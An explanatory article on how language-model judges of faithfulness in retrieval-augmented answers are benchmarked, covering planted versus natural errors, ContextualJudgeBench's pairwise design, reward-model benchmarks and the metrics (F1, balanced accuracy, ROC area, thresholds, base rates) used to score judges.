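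The tests cover seven failure modes, including irrelevant or missing information, wrongly refusing to answer, and answering when the passages are off-topic. Three of the 16 test types contain a faithfulness error: a wrong citation, a missing citation, or a distorted fact. (Muller and colleagues count citation errors as unfaithful, which is broader than the definition used here.) Seven other types contain answers that should get full marks. In two of these, the passages include absurd information and the answer repeats it, so a judge that relies on its own knowledge will wrongly mark the answer down.

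GPT-4 passed 95% of the tests, close to human annotators' 96%. Llama 3 70B, the best open model without extra training, passed 79%. These totals cover six scores. On faithfulness, one of the six, GPT-4 passed 92% and Llama 3 70B passed 74%. The faithfulness figures are less impressive than they look because only 27 of the 144 tests contain a faithfulness error, so a judge that missed all 27 but got the other tests right would pass 81%.

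Developers often assess a cheaper judge by how well its scores correlate with those of a strong one. Muller and colleagues compared several judges with GPT-4 on 200 other answers and found that this method can be misleading. Prometheus 2 8x7B, an open model trained specifically for grading, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with GPT-4 when scoring whether answers were complete, against 0.43 for Mixtral 8x7B, the general model it was built from. But Prometheus 2 passed only 25% of the completeness tests, while Mixtral passed 61%.

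A judge can correlate perfectly with GPT-4 and still fail tests, because rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. If GPT-4 gives three answers 5, 3 and 1 and another judge gives them 4, 3 and 2, the correlation is perfect, but the second judge fails any test that requires a 5 for a flawless answer. Prometheus 2 had the most trouble with the highest and lowest scores. The effect was weaker for faithfulness, which is scored yes or no. On faithfulness, the 8x7B version of Prometheus 2 agreed with GPT-4 more than Mixtral did (F1 of 0.75 against 0.61), but both passed 72% of the tests.

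### Checking a planted item

An answer labelled unfaithful must actually contain an error, but models told to write one sometimes fail, and the answers labelled faithful can contain natural errors that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues therefore call the control over labels that comes from planting errors an illusion. In *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of code completions, Claude Sonnet wrote faulty versions for about 40,000 pairs, and judges had to accept the good completion and reject the faulty one. But some of the "faulty" code was valid, so a judge that correctly accepted it lost marks. For the final benchmark, the builders ran the code to check the labels. Prose can't be checked this way, so a person has to read the answer against the whole passage, including any sentence that happens to support the edited version.

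The deliberate error should be the only difference between the original answer and the altered one. A model asked to turn "eight years" into "six years" may also rewrite the sentence or drop a clause, and the judge's verdict may then depend on those changes instead of the error. A program can compare the two versions word by word, and the HaluBench prompt required GPT-4o to record its change. The check is harder when someone edits the passage instead, because the generator then writes a new answer, which may contain a natural error.

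An answer's style or length should not reveal that it is wrong. Li and colleagues limited each hallucinated answer to about five words more than the right one. But many of the right answers are only a word or two long, such as "Conservative", so five extra words could still make the false ones easy to spot.

Chen and colleagues found strong signs that a model can spot HaluEval's invented answers without checking them against the passages. A Mistral 7B model that they fine-tuned on HaluEval reached an F1 of 0.996, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 0.83. The Mistral model had probably learned what ChatGPT's invented answers look like, since a small model is unlikely to read passages that much better than Claude. Fine-tuning on natural errors did not give it nearly as large a lead over Claude.

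Each editing model may leave its own patterns in the errors it plants. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024), detectors trained on one model's planted errors and tested on more from the same model had an average F1 of 0.938. With the same amount of training data drawn from several models, the average fell to 0.912, which suggests that the models' errors differ slightly. Prompted models, which could not learn these patterns, averaged 0.613. Training a classifier on the answers alone would show whether such patterns are enough to identify the planted errors.

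### Do scores on planted errors predict scores on natural ones?

Several studies have scored the same judges on both natural and planted errors. In the most recent, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and five decision models, which return a verdict and a probability without an explanation. The natural errors came from FAVABench, a set of ChatGPT and Llama responses with human labels. The planted errors came from HADTest, where GPT-4o had inserted a single error into each response and two people had checked it. The judges saw no passage, so the study tested factual correctness.

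All six judges had a higher balanced accuracy on the planted errors, both for contradictions of known facts and for fabrications. That makes planted errors look easier, but the share of errors each judge missed tells a more complicated story:

| Judge | Contradictions missed, natural | Contradictions missed, planted | Fabrications missed, natural | Fabrications missed, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
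| GPT-6 Sol | 17% | 28% | 41% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5% | 27% | 15% | 9% |
| Perplexity Decider | 28% | 41% | 56% | 8% |
| Jev | 38% | 42% | 25% | 5% |
| clef | 48% | 50% | 74% | 28% |
| d1 | 59% | 47% | 80% | 23% |

Planted fabrications were much easier to catch than natural ones, perhaps because GPT-4o invented conspicuous things, such as a "chromoflare device" listed among the great inventions of the twentieth century. But five of the six judges missed more of the planted contradictions than of the natural ones. Their balanced accuracy was higher on the planted contradictions only because they raised far fewer false alarms on HADTest's correct responses. Jev had the highest balanced accuracy on natural fabrications but the fourth highest on planted ones, while Perplexity's model went from fourth to first. With only 351 natural items, some of these differences could be due to chance, and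 the two datasets differ in other ways.

Chen and colleagues ran several methods on HaluEval's planted errors and on three sets of natural errors, this time with passages. Each score below is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a method rates a random unfaithful answer as more suspect than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. For a judge that answers only yes or no, the area equals balanced accuracy. SelfCheckGPT samples several more answers from a model and checks whether they agree with the one under test.

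| Method | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth questions | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.999 | 0.871 | not tested | 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.733 | 0.795 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.692 | 0.766 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the much higher F1 scores on HaluEval that planted errors are easier to detect. This is clearly right for the fine-tuned model but doubtful for the prompted judge, Claude, at least on RAGTruth. Claude catches nearly the same share of unfaithful answers on RAGTruth as on HaluEval (86% against 87%), with a slightly lower rate of false alarms. Its F1 is lower on RAGTruth because fewer than a fifth of the test answers there are unfaithful, compared with half of HaluEval's answers. Claude does worse on Dolly and TRIVIA+, but their passages are much longer than HaluEval's, which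 could account for some of the difference.

The ranking of methods is less stable across benchmarks. SelfCheckGPT does better than the prompted judge on HaluEval, but it is barely better than guessing on RAGTruth's questions.

HaluBench's results suggest that planted errors can at least be used to rank general-purpose models. *Lynx* reports complete, consistent scores for six prompted judges with no special training: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, two sizes of Llama 3, and Mistral 7B. Their order by average accuracy on the five planted datasets is almost the same as their order on RAGTruth, with only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo changing places. The models differ widely in ability, so this was not a demanding test.

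Fine-tuning on planted errors can make a judge better at catching planted errors but worse at judging real answers. Training Llama 3 70B to produce the larger Lynx model raised its average on the planted datasets from 79.3% to 88.8% but lowered its accuracy on RAGTruth from 83.8% to 80.2%. In a further experiment, adding 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data raised accuracy on RAGTruth to 85.8%. The RAGTruth figures are hard to interpret, however, because only 160 of its 900 answers are unfaithful, so a judge that passed every answer would score 82.2%. The same problem affects the 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies, labelled by people, that HaluEval includes alongside its planted errors. Two older OpenAI models scored 80.4% on these replies, almost exactly what they would have scored by passing all of them.

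Studies of related tasks disagree. *HalOmi* (2023), a benchmark for machine translation, compared detection methods on natural translations and on translations from a deliberately disturbed model, and warns that conclusions from the disturbed model probably don't carry over to natural translations. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) reports the opposite for conflicts between retrieved documents. Five generators recognised synthetic conflicts about as often as natural ones, with a difference of 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the study tested generators rather than judges, included only 27 natural conflicts, and counted any difference within 0.2 as equivalent. On the same items, the generators' faithfulness scores were 0.143 lower for synthetic conflicts than for natural ones.

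The evidence supports using planted errors to find a judge's weaknesses more than to estimate its accuracy. Planted errors can cover failures that are rare in natural collections, such as GroUSE's absurd passages. A developer can also create new tests from a company's own documents, which no judge has seen in training, and answers from the generator now in service. A judge that misses simple contradictions planted in this material has a real fault. A high score is less informative, especially for a detector whose training data came from the same model that planted the errors.

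The overall percentage of errors a judge catches also depends on the mix of error types the builder chooses. Liu and colleagues tested their judges on ContraDoc, a set of documents with planted self-contradictions. Perplexity's model caught 91% of the contradictions made by inserting a new sentence and 32% of those made by replacing an existing one. A benchmark builder could give the same model almost any score between those two figures by changing the proportions of each type.

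## How does a benchmark of answer pairs work, and how have judges done on it?

In pairwise grading, a judge sees two answers to the same question and context and picks the better one. Developers often want this comparison, for example when they replace a generator and need to know whether the new one's answers are better. Pairs also make the benchmark easier to build, because the builder only has to decide which answer is better, not how serious a fault must be before an answer fails.

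A pair is hard to label when one answer is better in one respect and worse in another. Suppose someone asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and how long it took to build, with the same invented passage as before. One answer is "It opened in March 1932", and the other is "It opened in March 1932, after about eight years of construction, and carries trains as well as cars". The first is faithful but leaves out the construction time, while the second answers both parts but adds a claim about trains that the passage doesn't support. Nobody can mark a judge right or wrong on this pair without first deciding whether faithfulness or completeness matters more.

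*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed order of criteria to decide which answer in a pair is better. Its benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, first appeared in March 2025 and contains 2,000 pairs.

### Four criteria and eight splits

If one answer is a refusal and the other isn't, the refusal is better only when the context lacks the necessary information. If both answers address the question, the more faithful one is better. If they are equally faithful, the more complete one is better, and if they are also equally complete, the more concise one is better. Under this rule, the short answer about the bridge is better because faithfulness comes before completeness.

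The pairs fall into eight splits of about 250 each. Two splits cover refusals, and each of the other criteria has one split for question answering and one for summaries. The two answers in a pair should be equal on the earlier criteria and differ on the one the split tests.

| Split | Better answer | Worse answer | Mean context (tokens) | Mean length, better / worse (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
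| Refusal, answerable question | answers | refuses | 1,444 | 108 / 95 |
| Refusal, unanswerable question | refuses | answers anyway | 418 | 64 / 63 |
| Faithfulness, questions | faithful | unfaithful | 414 | 99 / 101 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | more faithful | less faithful | 1,754 | 97 / 91 |
| Completeness, questions | complete | omits something | 658 | 98 / 113 |
| Completeness, summaries | more complete | less complete | 1,066 | 93 / 89 |
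| Conciseness, questions | concise | padded | 1,086 | 116 / 281 |
| Conciseness, summaries | more concise | less concise | 1,557 | 77 / 118 |

### Where the pairs come from

Xu and colleagues built the pairs from existing datasets. Where people had already scored several answers to the same input, the team paired answers whose scores differed clearly on one criterion. Otherwise, the team prompted a strong language model either to write an answer with a particular fault or to rework a good answer.

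For the answerable questions in the refusal splits, the better answers come from the long-answer dataset behind *RAG-QA Arena*. A model wrote the refusals, under instructions to make them convincing and name specific missing information. In one pair, the user asks how to add a line break to an Excel cell on a Mac. The passages give the key combination several times, but the model still refuses on the grounds that they don't cover different versions of macOS.

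The unanswerable questions come from FaithEval. In these pairs, the better answer is a refusal, and the worse one comes from a model instructed to give a specific answer whatever the passages contain. One question is how many feet lower the largest lake in New Hampshire sits than Lake Kanasatka. The passages don't give either lake's elevation. The worse answer says so but gives two figures anyway.

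The faithfulness split for question answering draws on five datasets. Two, RAGTruth and QA-Feedback, already had human labels for errors. For the other three, Xu and colleagues treated the supplied answer as faithful and had a model write an unfaithful one. Their prompt allowed the unfaithful answer to be a correct answer to the question, so a judge that relies on its own knowledge could easily prefer it. They reviewed the pairs by hand. They give a single score for the whole split, so a reader can't tell how much of a judge's success came from the pairs with model-written unfaithful answers.

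For summaries, all the faithfulness pairs come from datasets with human labels, including RAGTruth, and nobody planted errors for the benchmark. The better summary in a pair needs a faithfulness score of at least 0.75 and a higher score than the other summary, so it can still be unfaithful. A judge can therefore choose correctly between two summaries that should both fail when graded individually.

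Earlier work had found that judges favour long answers, so Xu and colleagues kept the better and worse answers similar in average length. In six of the splits, the means differ by at most 15 tokens. Matching was impossible for conciseness, where the worse answer is usually longer. In the other splits it is only approximate, because the two answers in a pair can differ in length even when the averages are close.

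### Scoring each pair in both orders

A judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, so Xu and colleagues ran every judge twice on each pair, with the better answer first in Run 1 and second in Run 2. They computed four measures from the two verdicts. Run accuracy is the share of pairs the judge gets right in one run. Consistent accuracy, the main score, is the share it gets right in both runs, and optimistic accuracy is the share it gets right in at least one. Consistency is the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer both times, right or wrong.

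Four imaginary judges show how these measures behave:

| Judge | Run 1 | Run 2 | Consistent accuracy | Optimistic accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Always picks the first answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Right 70% of the time, independently in each order | 70% | 70% | 49% | 91% | 58% |
| Right on 70% of pairs, unaffected by order | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |

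The coin-flipper is right in both orders with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. The judge that always picks the first answer is right only when the better answer comes first, so it is never right in both orders and scores 0%. A judge that is right 70% of the time, independently in each order, scores 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The judge in the last row is no more accurate in a single run, but its consistent accuracy is 21 points higher. Consistent accuracy therefore depends both on how often a judge recognises the better answer and on whether it keeps its choice when the order changes.

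If C is consistent accuracy and O is optimistic accuracy, the average accuracy over the two runs is (C + O) / 2. The share of pairs on which the judge changes its choice is O − C, and the share it gets wrong in both orders is 1 − O.

### Results by split

Xu and colleagues tested eleven models fine-tuned for grading and nine general-purpose models. OpenAI's o1 had the highest average over the eight splits, at 55.3%, followed by o3-mini (52.6%) and DeepSeek-R1 (51.9%). All three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

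The table gives consistent accuracy for four of the twenty judges. R1-Distill is Llama 3.3 70B further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and SFRJudge-70B is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned for grading. The last two columns are for RAGAS and MiniCheck-7B, which score each answer separately. MiniCheck-7B is a detector that estimates the probability that a context supports a text.

| Split | o1 | R1-Distill | SFRJudge-70B | GPT-4o | RAGAS | MiniCheck-7B |
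|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, answerable | 96.0 | 89.6 | 87.6 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 93.6 |
| Refusal, unanswerable | 48.4 | 50.4 | 32.4 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 20.4 |
| Faithfulness, questions | 84.4 | 74.0 | 60.8 | 68.0 | 78.8 | 83.2 |
| Faithfulness, summaries | 59.2 | 48.4 | 54.8 | 50.8 | 54.4 | 70.4 |
| Completeness, questions | 48.4 | 42.4 | 40.8 | 39.6 | 22.4 | – |
| Completeness, summaries | 63.7 | 57.4 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 23.1 | – |
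| Conciseness, questions | 15.3 | 19.2 | 44.7 | 12.9 | – | – |
| Conciseness, summaries | 27.0 | 29.5 | 36.1 | 22.5 | – | – |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 45.8 | – | – |

A judge's average score across the eight splits is a poor guide to how well it checks faithfulness, because only two of the splits test that directly. R1-Distill and SFRJudge-70B have the same average, but R1-Distill is 13 points better at picking the faithful answer to a question. SFRJudge-70B makes up the difference mostly on conciseness.

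MiniCheck-7B comes within about a point of o1 on questions and beats it by 11 points on summaries, but the scoring favors MiniCheck. It scores each answer alone, so order cannot affect it, and guessing would give it 50%. o1 has to be right in both orders, so guessing would give it 25%. Comparing MiniCheck with a single o1 run is fairer. In the better of its two runs, o1 got 90.0% of the question-answering pairs and 66.8% of the summary pairs right. That puts o1 ahead on questions and cuts MiniCheck's lead on summaries to 3.6 points, or nine pairs out of 250, which could be chance. MiniCheck's result is still strong for such a small model.

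On unanswerable questions, MiniCheck picks the made-up answer over the refusal about four times in five. A refusal mostly describes what the passages lack, so a detector that looks for supporting text may find little. RAGAS scores best on these questions, perhaps because many of the refusals also describe what the passages do contain, and it can confirm some of those statements.

All the stronger judges found faithfulness harder to assess in summaries than in answers to questions. This may be because the summaries have contexts about four times as long, because their errors are natural, or because the better summary may itself be faulty. The published scores do not distinguish between these explanations. Reasoning ability doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, because the extra training that turned Llama 3.3 70B into R1-Distill raised its score on questions from 68.0% to 74.0% but left its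 score on summaries at 48.4%.

Scores on the two refusal splits should be read together. A judge that always preferred the refusal would score 0% on answerable questions and 100% on unanswerable ones, averaging 50%, double the score from random guessing. Several judges strongly favor one type of response. Skywork-8B, a small model fine-tuned for grading, scored 60.8% on answerable questions and 12.0% on unanswerable ones, while Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built from, scored 28.0% and 43.2%. Xu and colleagues suspect that judges' training data contains few examples in which refusing is right, and that fine-tuning therefore teaches judges to prefer any answer to none.

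Extra computation at grading time gave mixed results. Three judges voting together rarely beat the best of the three, and taking the majority of ten sampled verdicts from one judge made little difference. EvalPlanner, a method in which the judge writes a marking scheme for each item before grading it, raised GPT-4o's average from 45.8% to 51.4%. GPT-4o's faithfulness score rose by six points on question answering but by only two on summaries. EvalPlanner slightly lowered GPT-4o-mini's average.

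### Order, length and the size of the context

Stronger judges are less sensitive to the order of the answers, but it still affects them. o1 was right on 66.2% of all pairs when the better answer came second, but on only 57.4% when it came first, a figure implied by its consistent accuracy (55.3%) and optimistic accuracy (68.3%). OpenAI's models tended to favour the second answer, while Llama models tended to favour the first. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reversing the order changed a generative judge's verdict on 22% of items, but changed the outcome on only 0.2% for a model that scored the answers one at a time.

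Xu and colleagues conclude that judges are inconsistent rather than consistently wrong. Their figures support this for OffsetBias, a fine-tuned 8B judge, which changed its choice when the answers were swapped on 40.5% of the pairs and was wrong in both orders on 26.9%. Its consistent accuracy (right in both orders) was 32.6%, and its optimistic accuracy (right in at least one) was 73.1%. But o1, the best judge, disagreed with the reference label in both orders on 31.7% of the pairs, more than twice the 13.0% on which it changed its choice.

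Optimistic accuracy rises when a judge is swayed by the order of the answers, so OffsetBias's higher score than o1 doesn't support their suggestion that fine-tuning may raise the upper limit of a judge's performance. A judge that always picks the first answer gets 100%, and one that picks at random gets 75%, which is more than either OffsetBias or o1.

The effect of length is harder to judge. Xu and colleagues averaged the consistent accuracy of six strong judges over pairs grouped by the length of the context and of the answers:

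| Context | Shortest answers (up to 32 tokens) | Longest answers (over 256 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | 57% | 58% |
| Over 1,024 tokens | 64% | 21% |

A long context did not lower accuracy when the answers were short. When the context and the answers were both long, accuracy fell below the 25% expected from random guessing. The same judges did badly when the worse answer was at least 128 tokens longer than the better one, and well when the better answer was longer. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards long answers.

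Such a bias is plausible, but these comparisons mix the splits together. Very long answers, and pairs in which the worse answer is much longer, probably come mostly from the conciseness split for question answering, where the padded answers average 281 tokens. Judges do badly on that split for reasons that may be unrelated to the difficulty of reading long texts. Comparisons by context length have a similar problem, because the contexts for summaries are much longer than those for most of the questions. Comparing long and short items within each faithfulness split would be a clearer test.

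### Right verdicts for the wrong reason

A judge can pick the better answer for a reason unrelated to the criterion that the split tests. For example, if a judge prefers the faithful answer because that answer is better written, the pair still counts as correct. To estimate how often this happens, Xu and colleagues took six judges that explain their verdicts and had GPT-4o read the explanation behind each correct verdict and decide whether the judge had relied mainly on the tested criterion. Counting only the verdicts that passed this check lowered consistent accuracy by about 20 points on average.

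Most of the loss was on completeness and conciseness. Correct verdicts on refusals and faithfulness generally rested on the right criterion, which is reassuring for anyone using those splits. But the check is limited because GPT-4o is also a language-model judge, and its consistent accuracy on the benchmark was 45.8%, although reading an explanation is an easier task. An explanation may also not reflect what produced the verdict. A judge can choose the longer answer because it is longer, then give a reason that sounds valid.

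Xu and colleagues also tested whether judges could apply a criterion without working through the whole order, by rerunning the benchmark with simpler instructions that named only the criterion for each split. The average for o1 rose from 55.3% to 63.1%, and nearly four-fifths of the gain came from the split for conciseness in question answering, where its score rose from 15.3% to 64.3%. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 15.7% to 90.6% on the same split. These judges could evidently identify the more concise answer. With the full instructions, they must have either rated the padded answer higher on an earlier criterion or ignored the order.

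The worse answers in that split may have encouraged them. A model made many of these answers by inserting direct quotations from the context, and its prompt included the claim that quotations would make the answer more authoritative. A judge told to put faithfulness first could reasonably see an answer full of quotations as better supported. The low scores on conciseness therefore partly reflect disagreement about whether the two answers tie on faithfulness and completeness.

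Naming the criterion made little difference to the faithfulness scores. o1's scores rose by 0.8 points on questions and 2.0 on summaries, so confusion about the order of criteria can't explain its difficulty with summaries. On refusals, the simpler instructions widened the gap between some judges' scores on answerable and unanswerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.0% on answerable questions and 93.6% on unanswerable ones, which means it chose the refusal almost every time.

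### The order of the criteria is a choice of values

Xu and colleagues justify putting refusals and faithfulness first by citing businesses' reports that inaccuracy is their biggest worry about AI systems. This seems right in medicine or law, since one invented dosage can matter more than several omissions. But the order is absolute, so even the smallest difference in faithfulness outweighs any difference in completeness.

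ContextualJudgeBench's rule may not suit every use, as the pair about the bridge shows. A tourist would probably prefer the answer that gives both the date and the construction time, even with an unsupported remark about trains, while an archivist might prefer the answer with nothing unsupported in it. Under the rule, the judge that agrees with the archivist is right, but the one that agrees with the tourist might be more useful to a company building a travel guide. Similarly, someone reading on a phone may care more about brevity than about a minor detail.

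The refusal criterion also goes beyond faithfulness, since a needless refusal loses for being unhelpful. This is sensible, but it means a judge's score on that split reflects its preference for useful answers as well as its ability to check whether answers are faithful.

A fixed order is useful because, without one, two people could label the same pair differently and both be right, which would make the reference labels of little use. Developers with other priorities can still use the benchmark by looking at the splits that matter to them and ignoring the average. But they can't use it to learn how a judge would weigh a small error against a large omission, because Xu and colleagues designed each pair to isolate one criterion.

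### Pairs for reward models

Developers also usually train and test reward models on answer pairs. A reward model typically gives each answer a separate numerical score, which developers use to train generators or to choose the best of several drafts. The model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher, and random guessing gets 50% of pairs right.

*RAG-RewardBench* (2024) has 1,485 pairs for testing reward models on RAG. They cover multi-step reasoning, detailed citation, knowing when to abstain, and handling conflicting passages. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B scored highest of the 45 models tested, with 78.3%. On ContextualJudgeBench, the same model ranked tenth of twenty judges, with a consistent accuracy of 39.6%, and it chose a correct refusal in 11.2% of the relevant pairs. The two overall scores, 78.3% and 39.6%, have different baselines, but the change in rank suggests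 that the benchmarks test different abilities.

In *RAGferee* (2025), Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues tested whether *RAG-RewardBench* requires a judge to read the passages by removing them and retesting four general reward models. Accuracy fell by only about four points, from between 67% and 74% to between 64% and 70%. The accuracy without passages is well above the 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that a judge can pick the better answer in some pairs without reading them. The small drop is weaker evidence, because it could simply mean that these models pay little attention to passages. Coman and colleagues conclude that the benchmark may reward general preferences about answers more than attention to the passages.

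Their own models did worse on *RAG-RewardBench* than general models did, which gave them a reason to look for a flaw. Their objection still needs an answer, but the pairs may be useful for other purposes. *RAG-RewardBench* reports that its labels correlate strongly with human annotations and that models with high scores are better at picking good drafts in RAG tasks.

RAGferee is mainly a method for making training pairs. Coman and colleagues started from MS MARCO questions and tried to match the passages behind each answer to full documents. If they could not find a document for one of the passages that the answer depended on, they marked the question as unanswerable. The remaining passages are often still relevant, so a model has to detect that the crucial information is missing.

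Several open models then answered the questions, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled each answer. For answerable questions, the preferred answer had to address the question and be accurate according to the passages, while the rejected answer failed to meet one of these requirements. For unanswerable questions, the preferred answer was a refusal. Coman and colleagues also balanced how often each generator's answers won and lost, so that a reward model could not learn to favour one generator's style. They did not compare DeepSeek-V3's labels with human ones and acknowledge that this may have introduced bias.

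The largest RAGferee model, which has 24 billion parameters, was trained on just 4,000 of these pairs and averaged 75.2% on ContextualJudgeBench, compared with 59.7% for the best general reward model tested. The RAGferee model scored 87.2% on faithfulness in question answering and 75.6% on faithfulness in summaries. Versions trained without the passages averaged only 52% to 57%, so the models trained with passages had learned to use them.

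Coman and colleagues' main comparison sets a reward model's 75.2% beside o1's 55.3%, which exaggerates the advance. They point out that chance is 50% for a reward model and 25% for a judge that must be right in both answer orders, but they still list the scores in one column. The lead is nine points instead of twenty when measured against o1's better single run, which scored 66.2%. On faithfulness in question answering, o1's single run is slightly ahead, at 90.0%.

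Nearly half of the gain over the best general reward model comes from the unanswerable questions, where the score rose from 23.2% to 81.6%. Another quarter comes from conciseness in question answering. The gains in faithfulness are smaller but still substantial, at 10 points on questions and 14 on summaries. Some of the faithfulness gain may come from the judge's familiarity with the material, because RAGTruth, one source of the benchmark's faithfulness pairs, also took its questions from MS MARCO.

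### Results from 2026

The judges that Xu and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger models have replaced them. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (September 2026) tests open-weight models and specialist reward models on ContextualJudgeBench. Most scored only slightly above the 50% that guessing would give on the paper's measure. Like the earlier judges, they also tended to wrongly prefer an attempted answer to a refusal when the context was insufficient.

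Many of these models favoured short answers, so they did well on conciseness and badly on completeness, the reverse of the pattern in 2025. The scoring method may be responsible, because the open-weight models' score for each answer was the probability they assigned to its text, not a written verdict. Without a correction for length, that probability shrinks with every added word. A result on this benchmark can therefore depend as much on how the verdict is obtained as on the model itself.

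Fine-tuning on a mix of legal pairs and ContextualJudgeBench pairs improved most scores, and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model did best overall. Because its training data included pairs of the same kind as the test, its lead probably overstates how well it would judge other material. The comparison doesn't include the leading commercial models, which would presumably do better than o1.

Judging faithfulness was still hard for more recent commercial models on a related task. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges of research agents, AI systems that gather evidence and write reports. GPT-5.3-codex was the most accurate judge of the finished reports, at 47.5%. Several of the strongest models were better at spotting badly structured tool calls than at spotting claims that departed from the evidence.

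## How is a judge scored when it sees one answer at a time?

To decide whether an answer is good enough to give a user, or to estimate how often a generator makes mistakes, a developer needs the judge to grade each answer by itself. A pairwise verdict shows only which of two answers is better. The judge passes each answer or flags it as unfaithful, and it can err by passing an unfaithful answer or flagging a faithful one. The usual metrics combine these two mistakes differently, so the choice of metric can change which judge looks best.

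### What each metric leaves out

Tamber and colleagues published a full set of counts for o3-mini, which graded FaithBench summaries using their FaithJudge method. Leaving aside the summaries with benign or questionable labels, its verdicts were:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful summaries | 322 | 74 | 396 |
| Faithful summaries | 27 | 176 | 203 |

These four counts are enough to work out most of the common metrics:

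| Metric | Calculation | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 322 / 396 | 81.3% | False alarms. A judge that flags everything gets 100%. |
| False-alarm rate | 27 / 203 | 13.3% | Misses. A judge that passes everything gets a perfect 0%. |
| Precision | 322 / 349 | 92.3% | Misses. It also depends on how common errors are. |
| F1 | 2 × 322 / (2 × 322 + 27 + 74) | 86.4% | Faithful answers correctly passed. It also depends on how common errors are. |
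| Balanced accuracy | (81.3% + 86.7%) / 2 | 84.0% | Which of the two mistakes the judge tends to make. |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It changes to 77.7% if one treats the faithful summaries as the class to find. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is 82.1%.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common errors are, but two judges with nearly the same balanced accuracy can make quite different mistakes. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) compared several commercial models on about 3,000 claims. One model caught 67.8% of the unsupported claims and passed 89.5% of the supported ones, while another caught 79.5% and passed 79.7%. Their balanced accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, but a hospital would probably want the second model, while a company whose staff must check every flagged claim might prefer the first.

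All these figures also depend on which items the benchmark includes. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. Counting all the benign and questionable summaries as unfaithful would lower its recall from 81% to 72%.

### From a score to a verdict

Many detectors, and some judges, give a number instead of a verdict, so someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which an answer counts as unfaithful. Suppose a detector gives four unfaithful answers suspicion scores of 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, and four faithful ones scores of 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, it passes all eight, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. With a threshold of 0.27, it catches three of the four unfaithful answers with no false alarms, and its balanced accuracy is 87.5%. With a threshold of 0.15, it catches all four but raises one false alarm, so its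 balanced accuracy is again 87.5%.

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. In this example, the unfaithful answer scores higher in 15 of the 16 pairings with a faithful one, so the area under the curve is 0.94. The area measures how well the scores separate the two groups, regardless of threshold, which is useful for comparing detectors whose scores run on different scales. But a high area doesn't guarantee good performance at the threshold in use, and this detector catches no unfaithful answers at a threshold of 0.5. The area also includes performance at false-alarm rates that no developer would accept.

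A poor threshold can make a good detector look weak. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) scored detectors on ten datasets, first with the threshold at the midpoint of each detector's range and then with a separate threshold for each dataset, chosen on validation items. With separate thresholds, the average balanced accuracy of SummaC-CV, an older entailment model, rose from 62.1% to 71.3%, which moved it from fifth to second among six earlier detectors. Tang, Laban and Durrett's best model gained only 0.4 points.

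Scores from a tuned threshold show how well a detector can work for a developer who has labelled examples from the same source. A developer without any has to rely on a default, so Tang and colleagues used the midpoint for their main results. The maintainers of their benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, still recommend tuning in practice, though *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* notes that it does little for the strongest language models. Choosing the threshold on the test items themselves is harder to defend, because the best of many thresholds will partly fit chance features of those items, especially in a small dataset, and make the score too high.

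### When errors are rare

A hypothetical judge catches 85% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones. The table shows its verdicts on two collections with 500 unfaithful answers each.

| | Half unfaithful | 5% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the collection | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Unfaithful answers flagged | 425 | 425 |
| Faithful answers flagged | 50 | 950 |
| Precision | 89% | 31% |
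| F1 | 87% | 45% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Share of all answers flagged | 47.5% | 13.75% |

The judge's skill is the same in both cases, but more than two-thirds of its flags in the second collection are false alarms because there are many more faithful answers to flag by mistake. A developer who saw 89% precision on a balanced benchmark and then used the judge on a fairly reliable generator would find its precision much lower. A pass is more trustworthy when errors are rare. About 99% of the answers the judge passes in the second collection are faithful, compared with 86% in the first.

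Real data show the same effect. The system that Hobbs and Hinson tested has a balanced accuracy of 88% on claims from RAGTruth and 82% on WiCE, a set of Wikipedia sentences paired with the web pages they cite. Only 8% of the RAGTruth claims are unsupported, compared with 69% of those in WiCE. The system's precision, calculated from the published rates, is lower on RAGTruth (about 34%) than on WiCE (about 88%).

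### Correcting the reported error rate

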